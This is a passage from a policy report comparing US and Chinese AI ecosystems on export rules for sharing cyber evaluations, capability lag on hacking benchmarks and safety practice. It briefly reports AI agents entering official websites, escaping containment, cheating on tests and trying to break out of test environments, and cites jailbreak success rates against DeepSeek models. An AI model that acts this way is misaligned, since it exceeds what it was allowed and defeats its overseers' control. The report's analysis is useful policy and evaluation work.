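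Allied institutes were not exempt. UK AISI had helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but after 12 June Anthropic would have needed a licence to let AISI's foreign staff use the model again. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Delegates from national institutes met in Seoul soon afterwards and asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, described their unease to Yoo (2026) in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

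The interruption lasted only eighteen days, but the end of the order did not guarantee access to later models. In September the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had received no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Commerce had withdrawn its June order by then, so it can't explain the lack of access. The University of Surrey advises mid-sized countries to negotiate access guarantees with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. A US guarantee would at least come from the government that can order a developer to cut off foreigners.

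### China's reporting rules and the Z.ai ledger

China's rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, require a product's maker to report a newly discovered flaw to the industry ministry within two days. They also forbid anyone to share details of an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. A tester in Shanghai who found an undisclosed flaw in Windows could report it to Microsoft but not to UK AISI.

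The rules also complicate sharing in the other direction. If AISI told a Chinese company about a flaw in its product, the company would have to tell the ministry, perhaps before it had a fix. AISI would have to consider that Chinese intelligence might learn of the flaw and use it. Chinese testers have a similar reason for caution. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries.

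Rules China introduced in 2025 require organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not necessarily to the public, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and broke into an American company, officials in Beijing might know long before the victim did. The United States has no general law requiring developers to disclose every such incident either. OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry for not telling the government sooner that the company's agents had entered official websites.

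Z.ai briefly went further than Chinese law required. It published a ledger of software flaws that its model GLM-5.3 had found, and said the ledger listed only flaws that were already public. It later removed the ledger, and now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases.

Homeland Security Newswire takes the removal to mean that the government may stop Chinese labs from disclosing information even when they want to. That is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show that officials ordered the removal. The company could have decided on it out of caution. If the flaws were already public, the ban on sharing undisclosed flaws with foreigners may not have applied. Either way, outsiders have lost a convenient record of what GLM-5.3 could find. The state databases may list the same flaws without showing that a model discovered them.

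China may also restrict access to its models. Reuters reported that Chinese leaders have considered limiting foreign use of some AI products. Discussing the report in the analyst newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, Colville argues that President Xi's public support for open source is vague enough to allow such limits.

### One package for London, Singapore and Beijing

Suppose an American lab has tested a closed model on a cyber range and wants to send its unpublished report, test software and elicitation notes to Britain's AISI, Singapore's institute and a state institute in Beijing. None of the material is classified. The lab's lawyers would have to check each file, but the law would probably apply as follows.

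| Item | Britain | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report with scores and methods | Probably no licence | Probably no licence | Probably no licence, unless the institute is on the Entity List or the report explains how to build an attack tool |
| Unpublished test software | Probably no licence, because an exception covers most attack tools | The same as Britain | Licence probably needed if the package includes controlled attack tools |
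| Elicitation notes | Unclear whether controlled, but the same exception would probably cover them | The same as Britain | Unclear, and a licence needed if they are controlled |

Most of the difference comes from a control that took effect in 2022. It covers software specially designed to create, deliver or direct "intrusion software", which roughly means programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or gain control. It also covers technology for developing intrusion software. An exception lets exporters send these items to most countries without a licence, but it generally excludes Chinese government bodies.

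The attack tools supplied with a simulated company network might be intrusion software, but the network itself is not. The lab could remove any unpublished tools and let the Beijing institute use public ones instead.

The elicitation notes are harder to classify. Advice on prompts and token budgets looks like ordinary technical information, since no specific control covers the model itself. But instructions for making an agent better at writing exploits could count as technology for developing intrusion software. BIS wrote that control before AI agents could write exploits, and its text doesn't specify when general advice about a model becomes advice about developing intrusion software.

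Britain and Singapore differ more on other kinds of sharing. A 1958 agreement allows the United States to share nuclear weapons information with Britain, but Singapore has no equivalent. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore. Singapore's institute could therefore receive the test software in minutes but have to wait for the hardware to run it.

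American labs have already given Britain more than this package. Anthropic gave the British and American institutes models without safeguards, details of how its safeguards worked, known weaknesses and real-time scores from its classifiers. If the Commerce Department again treated each use of a model as an export, Anthropic might need a licence for a British tester to repeat that work.

The nationality of the recipients' staff also matters. If someone at AISI explained controlled technology to a colleague who was a Chinese citizen, American law could treat that as a further export to China. The lab would have to ask AISI to limit who read the notes, even though it had been free to send them to London.

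Publishing the software would avoid the licence problem for all three institutes, so American law makes it easier to release a test publicly than to share it with one institute in Beijing. Publication works for a retired cyber range, but not for elicitation notes that the lab wants only trusted testers to see.

Chinese law would also restrict the Beijing institute's reply. The institute could send back its scores and point out mistakes in the software, but it could not tell the American lab about any new flaw its tests had found in another company's product.

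## How far apart the ecosystems are in capability

The usefulness of an American cyber test to the institute in Beijing depends partly on how soon Chinese models will be able to do what the test measures. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the leading American ones.

Researchers express the gap between ecosystems as a capability lag, the time between one ecosystem reaching a level of performance and another reaching it. To calculate it, a tester scores a new model and measures the time between the frontier (the most capable models of the time) first reaching that score and the new model's release. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On a set of short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model that Anthropic had released in February, so its lag on those tasks was four months.

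A model's lag can differ on every test, and it also depends on the starting date. A lag counted from the model's release stays fixed, while one counted from today grows until a better model comes out.

### Chinese models and open-weight models

People often merge two comparisons: American models with Chinese ones, and closed models with open-weight ones. CAISI, the American testing centre, plots separate trends for the two countries. Britain's AISI and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compare closed models with open ones. The two comparisons mostly cover the same models, because the leading American models are closed and the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

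The lag of Chinese models behind American ones can differ from the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish its weights up to eleven days later, so for a short time the strongest Chinese model in the institutes' tests was closed. The difference could last much longer if Beijing restricted foreign access to Chinese models or an American company published the weights of its best model.

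A Chinese developer or institute can use the lag between the countries to estimate how soon it will need a particular test, while the lag between closed and open weights matters more to a hospital, in any country, that needs to estimate how soon an attacker could run a similar model with no filters.

### What the cyber tests found

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty, which gives a four-month lag. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

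The models did worse on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence, since it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep track of a long task.

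AISI concluded from these results that open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for those released between January and September 2025. The new estimate is low for DeepSeek. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for cyber even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on that test is at least seven months and probably more.

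CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber, using different tests and item response theory, a statistical method from school examinations. The method assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve the task about 91% of the time. The scale allows comparisons between models that took different tests. But it reduces each model's ability to a single number, so it would hide the difference between a model that is better at finding flaws and one that is better at exploiting them.

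That difference is large for Kimi K3. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

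The two institutes did not convert these scores into months, but AISI's earlier results on The Last Ones allow a rough conversion. In April, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22, so the frontier passed 17 steps about three months before Kimi K3 came out. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, which no model had done before April. When the frontier has just advanced quickly, a model that is only a few months behind can still score much lower.

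But ten runs are too few to rely on that figure. Without the one complete run, Kimi K3's average would fall to about 15 steps, slightly below Opus 4.6's, and its lag would be at least five months.

### Four assessments of GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, two months after GLM-5.2. CAISI estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* in The Straits Times.

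GLM-5.3 came closer still in Anthropic's tests, producing working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after the company announced it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but its result is close to CAISI's.

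Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-step attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical, so the completion rates of 23% and 90% are not comparable. The GLM-5.3 result doesn't measure the lag in months either, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The lag would be eight months if GLM-5.3 is only at the start of the same path, and less if it is further along.

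Epoch AI's figure of 6-7 months probably doesn't conflict with CAISI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines many cyber benchmarks. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scores 160 on it. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, and in April GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Mythos Preview 165. The frontier therefore passed 160 in April, four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Epoch seems to have counted back from October, when it published the comparison. By the definition of capability lag, its data also give about four months.

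### General ability and biology

Lags in general ability vary more than those in cyber. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch's general index between January and May 2026. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In May, CAISI (2026) had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. An average lag for whichever open model was best at the time will be shorter than the lag of a particular model that wasn't the best.

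There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers an evaluation by SaferAI, a French non-profit, that puts GLM-5.2 "a few months" behind leading American models in both cyber and biology. That estimate is too vague to plan with. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions that includes biology, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, a difference well within the margin of error. The test is too easy for both models, so it cannot show whether one lags behind the other. CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, and did not check whether the answers were correct.

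AISI warns that the lag it found in cyber capabilities should not be used to estimate the lag in biology. A developer can improve a model's hacking by having it practise on simulated networks, but this does not give it practice in growing a virus.

The table below compares the main estimates. One is from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models on 291 hacking tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

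| Source | Model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Open models | 291 cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
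| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months from October, about 4 from release |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | Best open models since January | Epoch's general index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks on several subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |

### Turning months into a factor

Models can change a great deal in four months. AISI measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, counted in the hours an expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

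If the length of the tasks that frontier models can do doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind can do tasks that are 2^(L/D) times shorter. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a four-month lag gives a factor of 1.8 and a seven-month lag gives 2.8. So when an open model can reliably do tasks that take an expert one hour, frontier models can do tasks that take roughly two to three hours. Lyptus estimated both the doubling time and the lag at 5.7 months, which gives a factor of exactly two.

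The factor depends on how quickly the length doubles. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would make the factors only 1.4 and 1.8 for lags of four and seven months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a still faster one. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lags would give factors of 2.5 and 5.

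A faster trend would not by itself change the lag in months. If an open model in October matches the best closed model from June, the lag is four months, however much closed models have improved since. The lag shortens only if open models reach each level sooner after closed models do.

The factor also doesn't measure danger, because a model that can do tasks three times as long won't necessarily do three times as much damage.

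### What could make the estimates wrong

American developers tend to hold finished models for months before releasing them, while Z.ai probably releases its models within days, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Suppose OpenAI finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and Z.ai finishes and releases an equally capable one in August. The lag is four months by release date but seven by completion date. Published estimates therefore probably understate the gap between the labs, though they are more accurate about what outsiders can use.

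Foreign testers may bring out less of a model's ability than its developer could, which makes the lag look longer. AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI tested it without the prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI reduced this problem by running the model on its own servers with Z.ai's settings and first checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores.

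Testers also usually give every model the same number of tokens, although the prices differ. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could run V4-Pro about 70 times. Repeating the run won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but if some runs get further by chance, the model's practical lag is shorter than the tests suggest.

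Training towards benchmarks makes a model look more capable than it is. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that it couldn't have been trained on.

A model may remember part of a test even without any intention to cheat. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used its memory of the original code to spot what had changed. Pogorelec reports that closed models do this too, so the effect on the lag is uncertain. But it makes all of them look better at finding flaws in unfamiliar software than they are.

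Distillation can make a lag uneven across skills, because a model trained on a closed model's answers improves most at tasks the closed model doesn't refuse. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. This is plausible, since American developers filter requests for exploits and a distiller would collect few good examples. If so, American companies partly control the lag, and stopping distillation would lengthen it.

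The measured gap may depend most on the choice of test. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures for two cyber tests. On CyberGym, which focuses on finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, it trailed Mythos 5 by 54.4% to 78.0%. A government could cite CyberGym to play down the gap or ExploitBench to dismiss Chinese models.

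### Closing or widening

AISI's figures are the best evidence that the cyber gap has narrowed, because the same institute produced both the old and new estimates. At a constant doubling time of 4.7 months, narrowing the gap from 6–10 months to 4–7 months would reduce the factor from 2.4–4.4 to 1.8–2.8.

On Epoch AI's general index, by contrast, the gap widened slightly, from an average of three months reported in October 2025 to four months in May 2026. In points, it grew from 7 to 8, a change so small that it could come from which models were on sale. The index also measures general ability, so this result doesn't contradict AISI's.

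The jump that closed models made in April is a better test of whether Chinese developers can keep up. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on its cyber index. If Chinese developers had stayed four months behind that trend, they would have needed about 11 months, until March 2027, to match Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 came close in four months.

It did so without a new base model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a trained model particular skills and behaviour. The company says cyber ability grew faster than it expected. An institute that finished testing GLM-5.2 in July could have had badly outdated results by the end of August.

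Since then the frontier has moved again. Mantell and Stewart put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 171 on the cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3, and caution that some scores come from only a few tests. People who say the gap is widening often mean this distance in points, which grows when American companies release new models and shrinks when Chinese companies do. Measured in months, the lag on cyber seems to have shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, and since then to have stayed near four months for the strongest Chinese releases. If it stays there, an open-weight model should reach 171 early in 2027. If none does until the summer, that would be good evidence that the lag had grown.

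### How long a safeguard has

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Anthropic used it this way. By the time Fasano and colleagues wrote about GLM-5.3, organisations with access to its Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes researchers who took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and gave them to GLM-5.3. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Months of warning are therefore of limited use to a software company whose updates reach users too late.

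Some people doubt that the deadline matters as much as developers have suggested. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, accepts that GLM-5.3 has crossed the threshold that made Mythos alarming, but argues that publishing Mythos's weights in April would have sped up an existing problem without causing a disaster. For example, an attacker still has to get a victim to visit a malicious website. Lambert wrote this after a wave of serious software flaws in October, and admits he is nervous about the prediction. Too little time has passed since August to settle it. Even on his view, defenders have many urgent repairs to make.

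The time available to share a safeguard starts when the developer that might share it first needs it. Anthropic had to decide how to restrict Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai faced a similar decision in August. If the United States and China had wanted to pass on what Anthropic learned, they would have had four months to agree terms, remove sensitive details, translate the material and train the people who would use it. The Frontier Model Forum needed about a year to settle what six companies under the same law could tell one another.

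The deadline is earlier still for an open-weight model, because its developer has to act before releasing the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of extra safety work. That is enough time to run a test the company already knows, but not to learn one that takes months of practice. The two governments would do better to agree now on how to share tests and warnings than to negotiate each time a new ability appears.

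An American developer could start an exchange earlier by sharing a test when it finishes a model instead of waiting until release. The extra months might double the time available, but the developer would also be telling a rival what its unreleased model can do.

Chinese evaluators can get some of the benefit without any agreement. The results AISI published on Mythos Preview in April were a fairly good forecast of what a Chinese developer would face by late summer. An institute in Shanghai that treats such results as warnings about China's next models can recruit staff and build tests in advance.

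Because of the lag, retired tests are also especially useful for a limited period. The Last Ones began to lose its value for AISI in May, when the best models could often finish it. With a lag of four to seven months, Chinese models would reach the same point between September and December 2026. Kimi K3's single complete run in July fits that schedule. If British officials took until the spring of 2027 to approve sending the range to Beijing, the strongest Chinese models could by then be finishing it too often for the results to distinguish them.

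## How far apart the ecosystems are in safety practice

Even if The Last Ones reached Beijing in time, a developer that had never run a long cyber test would struggle to use it. Practice lag is the gap, in time or distance, between how ecosystems test, safeguard and report on their models. It need not match capability lag. A lab could finish a model four months after its American competitors and still be years from testing it as thoroughly as they do. An ecosystem can also be further ahead in practice than in capability. Singapore has no frontier developer, but its institute has led joint tests for the international network.

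### Why months are a poor measure

Safety practices have no common score, so a gap in them can't be measured in months the way a capability gap can, and comparing the dates when labs adopted them can mislead. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, and Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) reports that vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 first, other users then got access, and Z.ai published the weights last. Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the document together, so this is partly the company's own account. Z.ai restricted access four months later than Anthropic, but the dates don't show that Anthropic can still withdraw Mythos, while Z.ai gave up control of GLM-5.3 when it published the weights.

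Ecosystems may also be heading in different directions. Chinese developers have to register models with a regulator, while American ones mostly write their own safety rules. Neither practice is an early version of the other, so the difference between them can't be measured in months.

A lag can shrink because the leader's safety practice gets weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach agreed danger levels. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. These changes brought them closer to companies with weaker pledges but didn't make anyone's models safer.

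### Published results and frameworks

Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety evaluation results with any release over the past year, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, credits the figure to Concordia AI, which released the 2026 edition of its annual report on Chinese AI safety in July.

A developer could count among the five by publishing just one set of scores on biased answers, and it would count the same as one that tested every model for help with weapons. Thorbecke gives no separate figures for cyber and biology, but at most five of the ten can have published results on either when releasing a model. She also gives no comparable count for American developers.

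The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, does compare countries. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey. The table shows the overall grades and the three areas closest to the practices discussed here.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
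| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | United States | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | D- |

All three Chinese companies in the index failed risk assessment, which is the clearest sign in the index that they lag in safety practice. This category covers dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, uplift studies, independent review, outside testing before release and rewards for people who report flaws. But the best American companies got only a C+ in it, and Mistral failed even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI law. xAI's overall grade was also lower than those of Z.ai and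 Alibaba.

The overall grades are a rougher guide, since they also reflect matters such as user privacy, military work and whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. They also depend partly on whether a company answered the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and the three companies with an F are among those four. The experts may have given lower grades because they couldn't see any good work those companies did.

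The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, so it leaves out GLM-5.3's staged release, OpenAI's failure to contain its agents in July, and the evaluators who have since moved into American companies.

A safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous and what to do about it. The institute's four criteria match the parts of a scheme that *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adapted from older industries. Under both, a company should identify its risks, analyse them against set limits, reduce them, and make particular people responsible for each decision.

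In June, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a framework. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. DeepSeek is under the same regulation as the other two but still got an F for its framework, so small differences between these grades don't mean much.

Having a framework doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. xAI has one, but the institute found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. Z.ai had none, yet it held back GLM-5.3's weights while it did more safety work. Frameworks are also easy to produce. METR (2025) released a complete example into the public domain. It is based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and has blanks for a developer to fill in. A company could publish a completed version within weeks and still have no one able to run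 the tests it describes.

Testing the safeguards directly avoids this problem. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, cites US government tests of DeepSeek's R1-0528. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard jailbreaks got harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American ones.

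That gap is very large, but it concerns one company's models, and R1-0528 dates from 2025. Users can train refusals out of open-weight models, so stronger refusals would mainly stop casual misuse and help businesses whose agents read untrusted web pages.

### Foreign methods in Chinese labs

Work at Shanghai AI Laboratory is good evidence that Chinese researchers already run their own dangerous-capability evaluations. The lab published a risk framework with Concordia AI, and its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied that framework in seven areas, including cyber attack and biological and chemical risks. According to the Foreign Affairs article, the lab tested 18 models.

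The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and crossing a red line means the risk is unacceptable. In July 2025, the lab found that no model had crossed a red line in any area, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyber. The Foreign Affairs article says the lab identified biological and chemical risks in most models, and compares the lab's observations with those of American developers.

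Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updated the 2025 edition seven months later with more complex cyber scenarios and tests of possible safeguards. Its five areas did not include biology. A government that wanted to compare biological results with the lab's would have had to use the 2025 edition, which predates several generations of stronger models.

Under the definition of transfer, the lab can clearly carry out the tests. Whether outsiders should trust the results depends on elicitation, as it does for American testers. The lab can't act on most of the results, because other organisations decide when to release the models it tests.

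Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 comes closer to a complete transfer. The company compared the model with Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It used the score partly as advertising, but it also released the model more cautiously by delaying the weights. Z.ai apparently needed no help from Berkeley to run the test or plan the release. It is unclear how much the score influenced the decision to delay.

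The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI in November also relies heavily on foreign work. Its recommendations draw on OpenAI's experiments in retraining open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse, British advice on safeguards, and research on filtering dangerous text out of training data.

Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. Before release, the developer should attack its own weights, for example by training away the refusals and measuring what the model can do. It should also set its danger thresholds lower than for a closed model, since it can't add filters or ban users later. It should retest whenever it changes the training data, training method, tools or release plan.

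This is good advice, but Z.ai has not committed to following it. Tse and colleagues report no results from such an attack on GLM-5.3. They also ask developers to set thresholds by judging the model, its likely users and society's defences as a whole. Two developers could follow that instruction carefully and still disagree about whether to publish the same model.

Chinese labs have also begun to report bad behaviour by their own agents. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the labs' 2026 papers describe agents cheating and trying to break out of test environments, much as OpenAI's did. A lab can find such behaviour only by examining what its agents did during a run as well as their scores, so the papers are evidence of good testing as well as of worrying models. They are less useful as warnings, because managers and officials decide what goes into them.

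Some Chinese developers are now working to fix safety problems. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered DeepSeek's measures against agents that cheat to get a better score, a new safety department at ByteDance and steps to curb cyber offence in Moonshot AI's Kimi. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. In an earlier edition of its report, Concordia AI counted papers with a substantial Chinese contribution and left out work on smaller models. Such a count measures research activity, but developers may not put that research into practice.

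### Tests that nobody publishes

The other five developers in Concordia AI's count may well have tested their models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research institute, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but that most published results don't name the model. Four months later, CAICT published its full security results for coding models for the first time, according to AI Safety in China.

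Chinese law also requires tests that American law does not. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a system of compulsory registration and testing, backed by technical standards, so a developer that publishes no test results has probably still shown some to the regulator. China's revised Cybersecurity Law also has an article on AI, but AI Safety in China concludes that the article creates no new binding obligations for developers.

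The compulsory tests may do little to reveal cyber or biological risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says that regulators still focus on information security and politically sensitive content, and that the leading labs generally treat safety as compliance. A lab with that attitude will get good at the tests the regulator requires, but it may never find out whether its model can hack into a hospital's computers if the regulator doesn't require a test for that.

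Several people at the conference blamed American limits on computing power, which they said left Chinese labs with less for testing. The shortage probably does rule out some expensive tests, such as retraining a large model to see what an attacker could make of it. But it doesn't explain a missing framework, which is only a document, and it is a poor explanation for missing cyber tests, since ten full runs of The Last Ones with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460 at the price Britain's AISI paid.

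Americans also leave a good deal unpublished. The White House has not published its testing framework, the government's testing centre has stopped reporting on particular systems, and OpenAI does not let one of its new assessors publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A foreign reader counting published American results in late 2026 might conclude that the government had cut back its testing, when it may only have stopped publishing the results.

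American testers seem to be ahead on cyber and biology, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the science of measuring AI safety relatively immature in China and elsewhere. A Chinese institute that copied the best American practice today would copy some methods that the Americans expect to replace.

### What China could pass on

Registration is the most obvious practice for the United States to borrow from China. Unlike the American government's voluntary agreements, a registration rule would ensure that officials knew about a powerful model before the public did. Sheehan argues that the United States can learn from China's regulatory tools without adopting its control of speech or its power over private companies. American regulators might ask developers for the results of cyber and biological tests but not regulate political content.

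The registration rules are public, so sharing them requires no technical exchange, as with the idea of a coded lock. Using them is difficult because Congress would have to require registration, and a testing centre with $10 million a year would have to read what the companies sent.

China also brings developers, researchers and security officials together to write standards. TC260, the national standards committee, has a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to AI Safety in China, the group's vice-chairs include people from CAICT, the national computer emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report from TC260 on the risks of AI agents. American standards writers can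 borrow from the report, but if they sent the working group a sensitive test, they would also be giving it to the ministry.

CAICT's practice of publishing results anonymously might appeal to American companies that fear embarrassment. A body that tested every company's models and published the results without names could show which weaknesses were common. Customers wouldn't learn which model to avoid, so this approach would work better for flaws that most models share than for a serious failure in one.

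American evaluators can also try Chinese tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of frontier-risk evaluations from a Beijing institute. Running them on an American model would show what Chinese testers look for and might uncover something that American tests miss.

China's system for labelling AI-generated content is probably less useful here. Labels help people recognise fakes, but they don't stop a cyber attack or a pathogen, and Tse and colleagues point out that users of open-weight models can remove the labels.

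China's most useful contribution may be its experience with open weights. The November framework contains a procedure that American companies that publish weights could adapt. Much of the research behind it came from the United States and Britain, so some of the ideas are already theirs, but the framework puts them in a more usable form. These companies would learn more from a frank account of what Z.ai's security partners found in GLM-5.3 and what Z.ai changed as a result.

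### Institutes without a frontier developer

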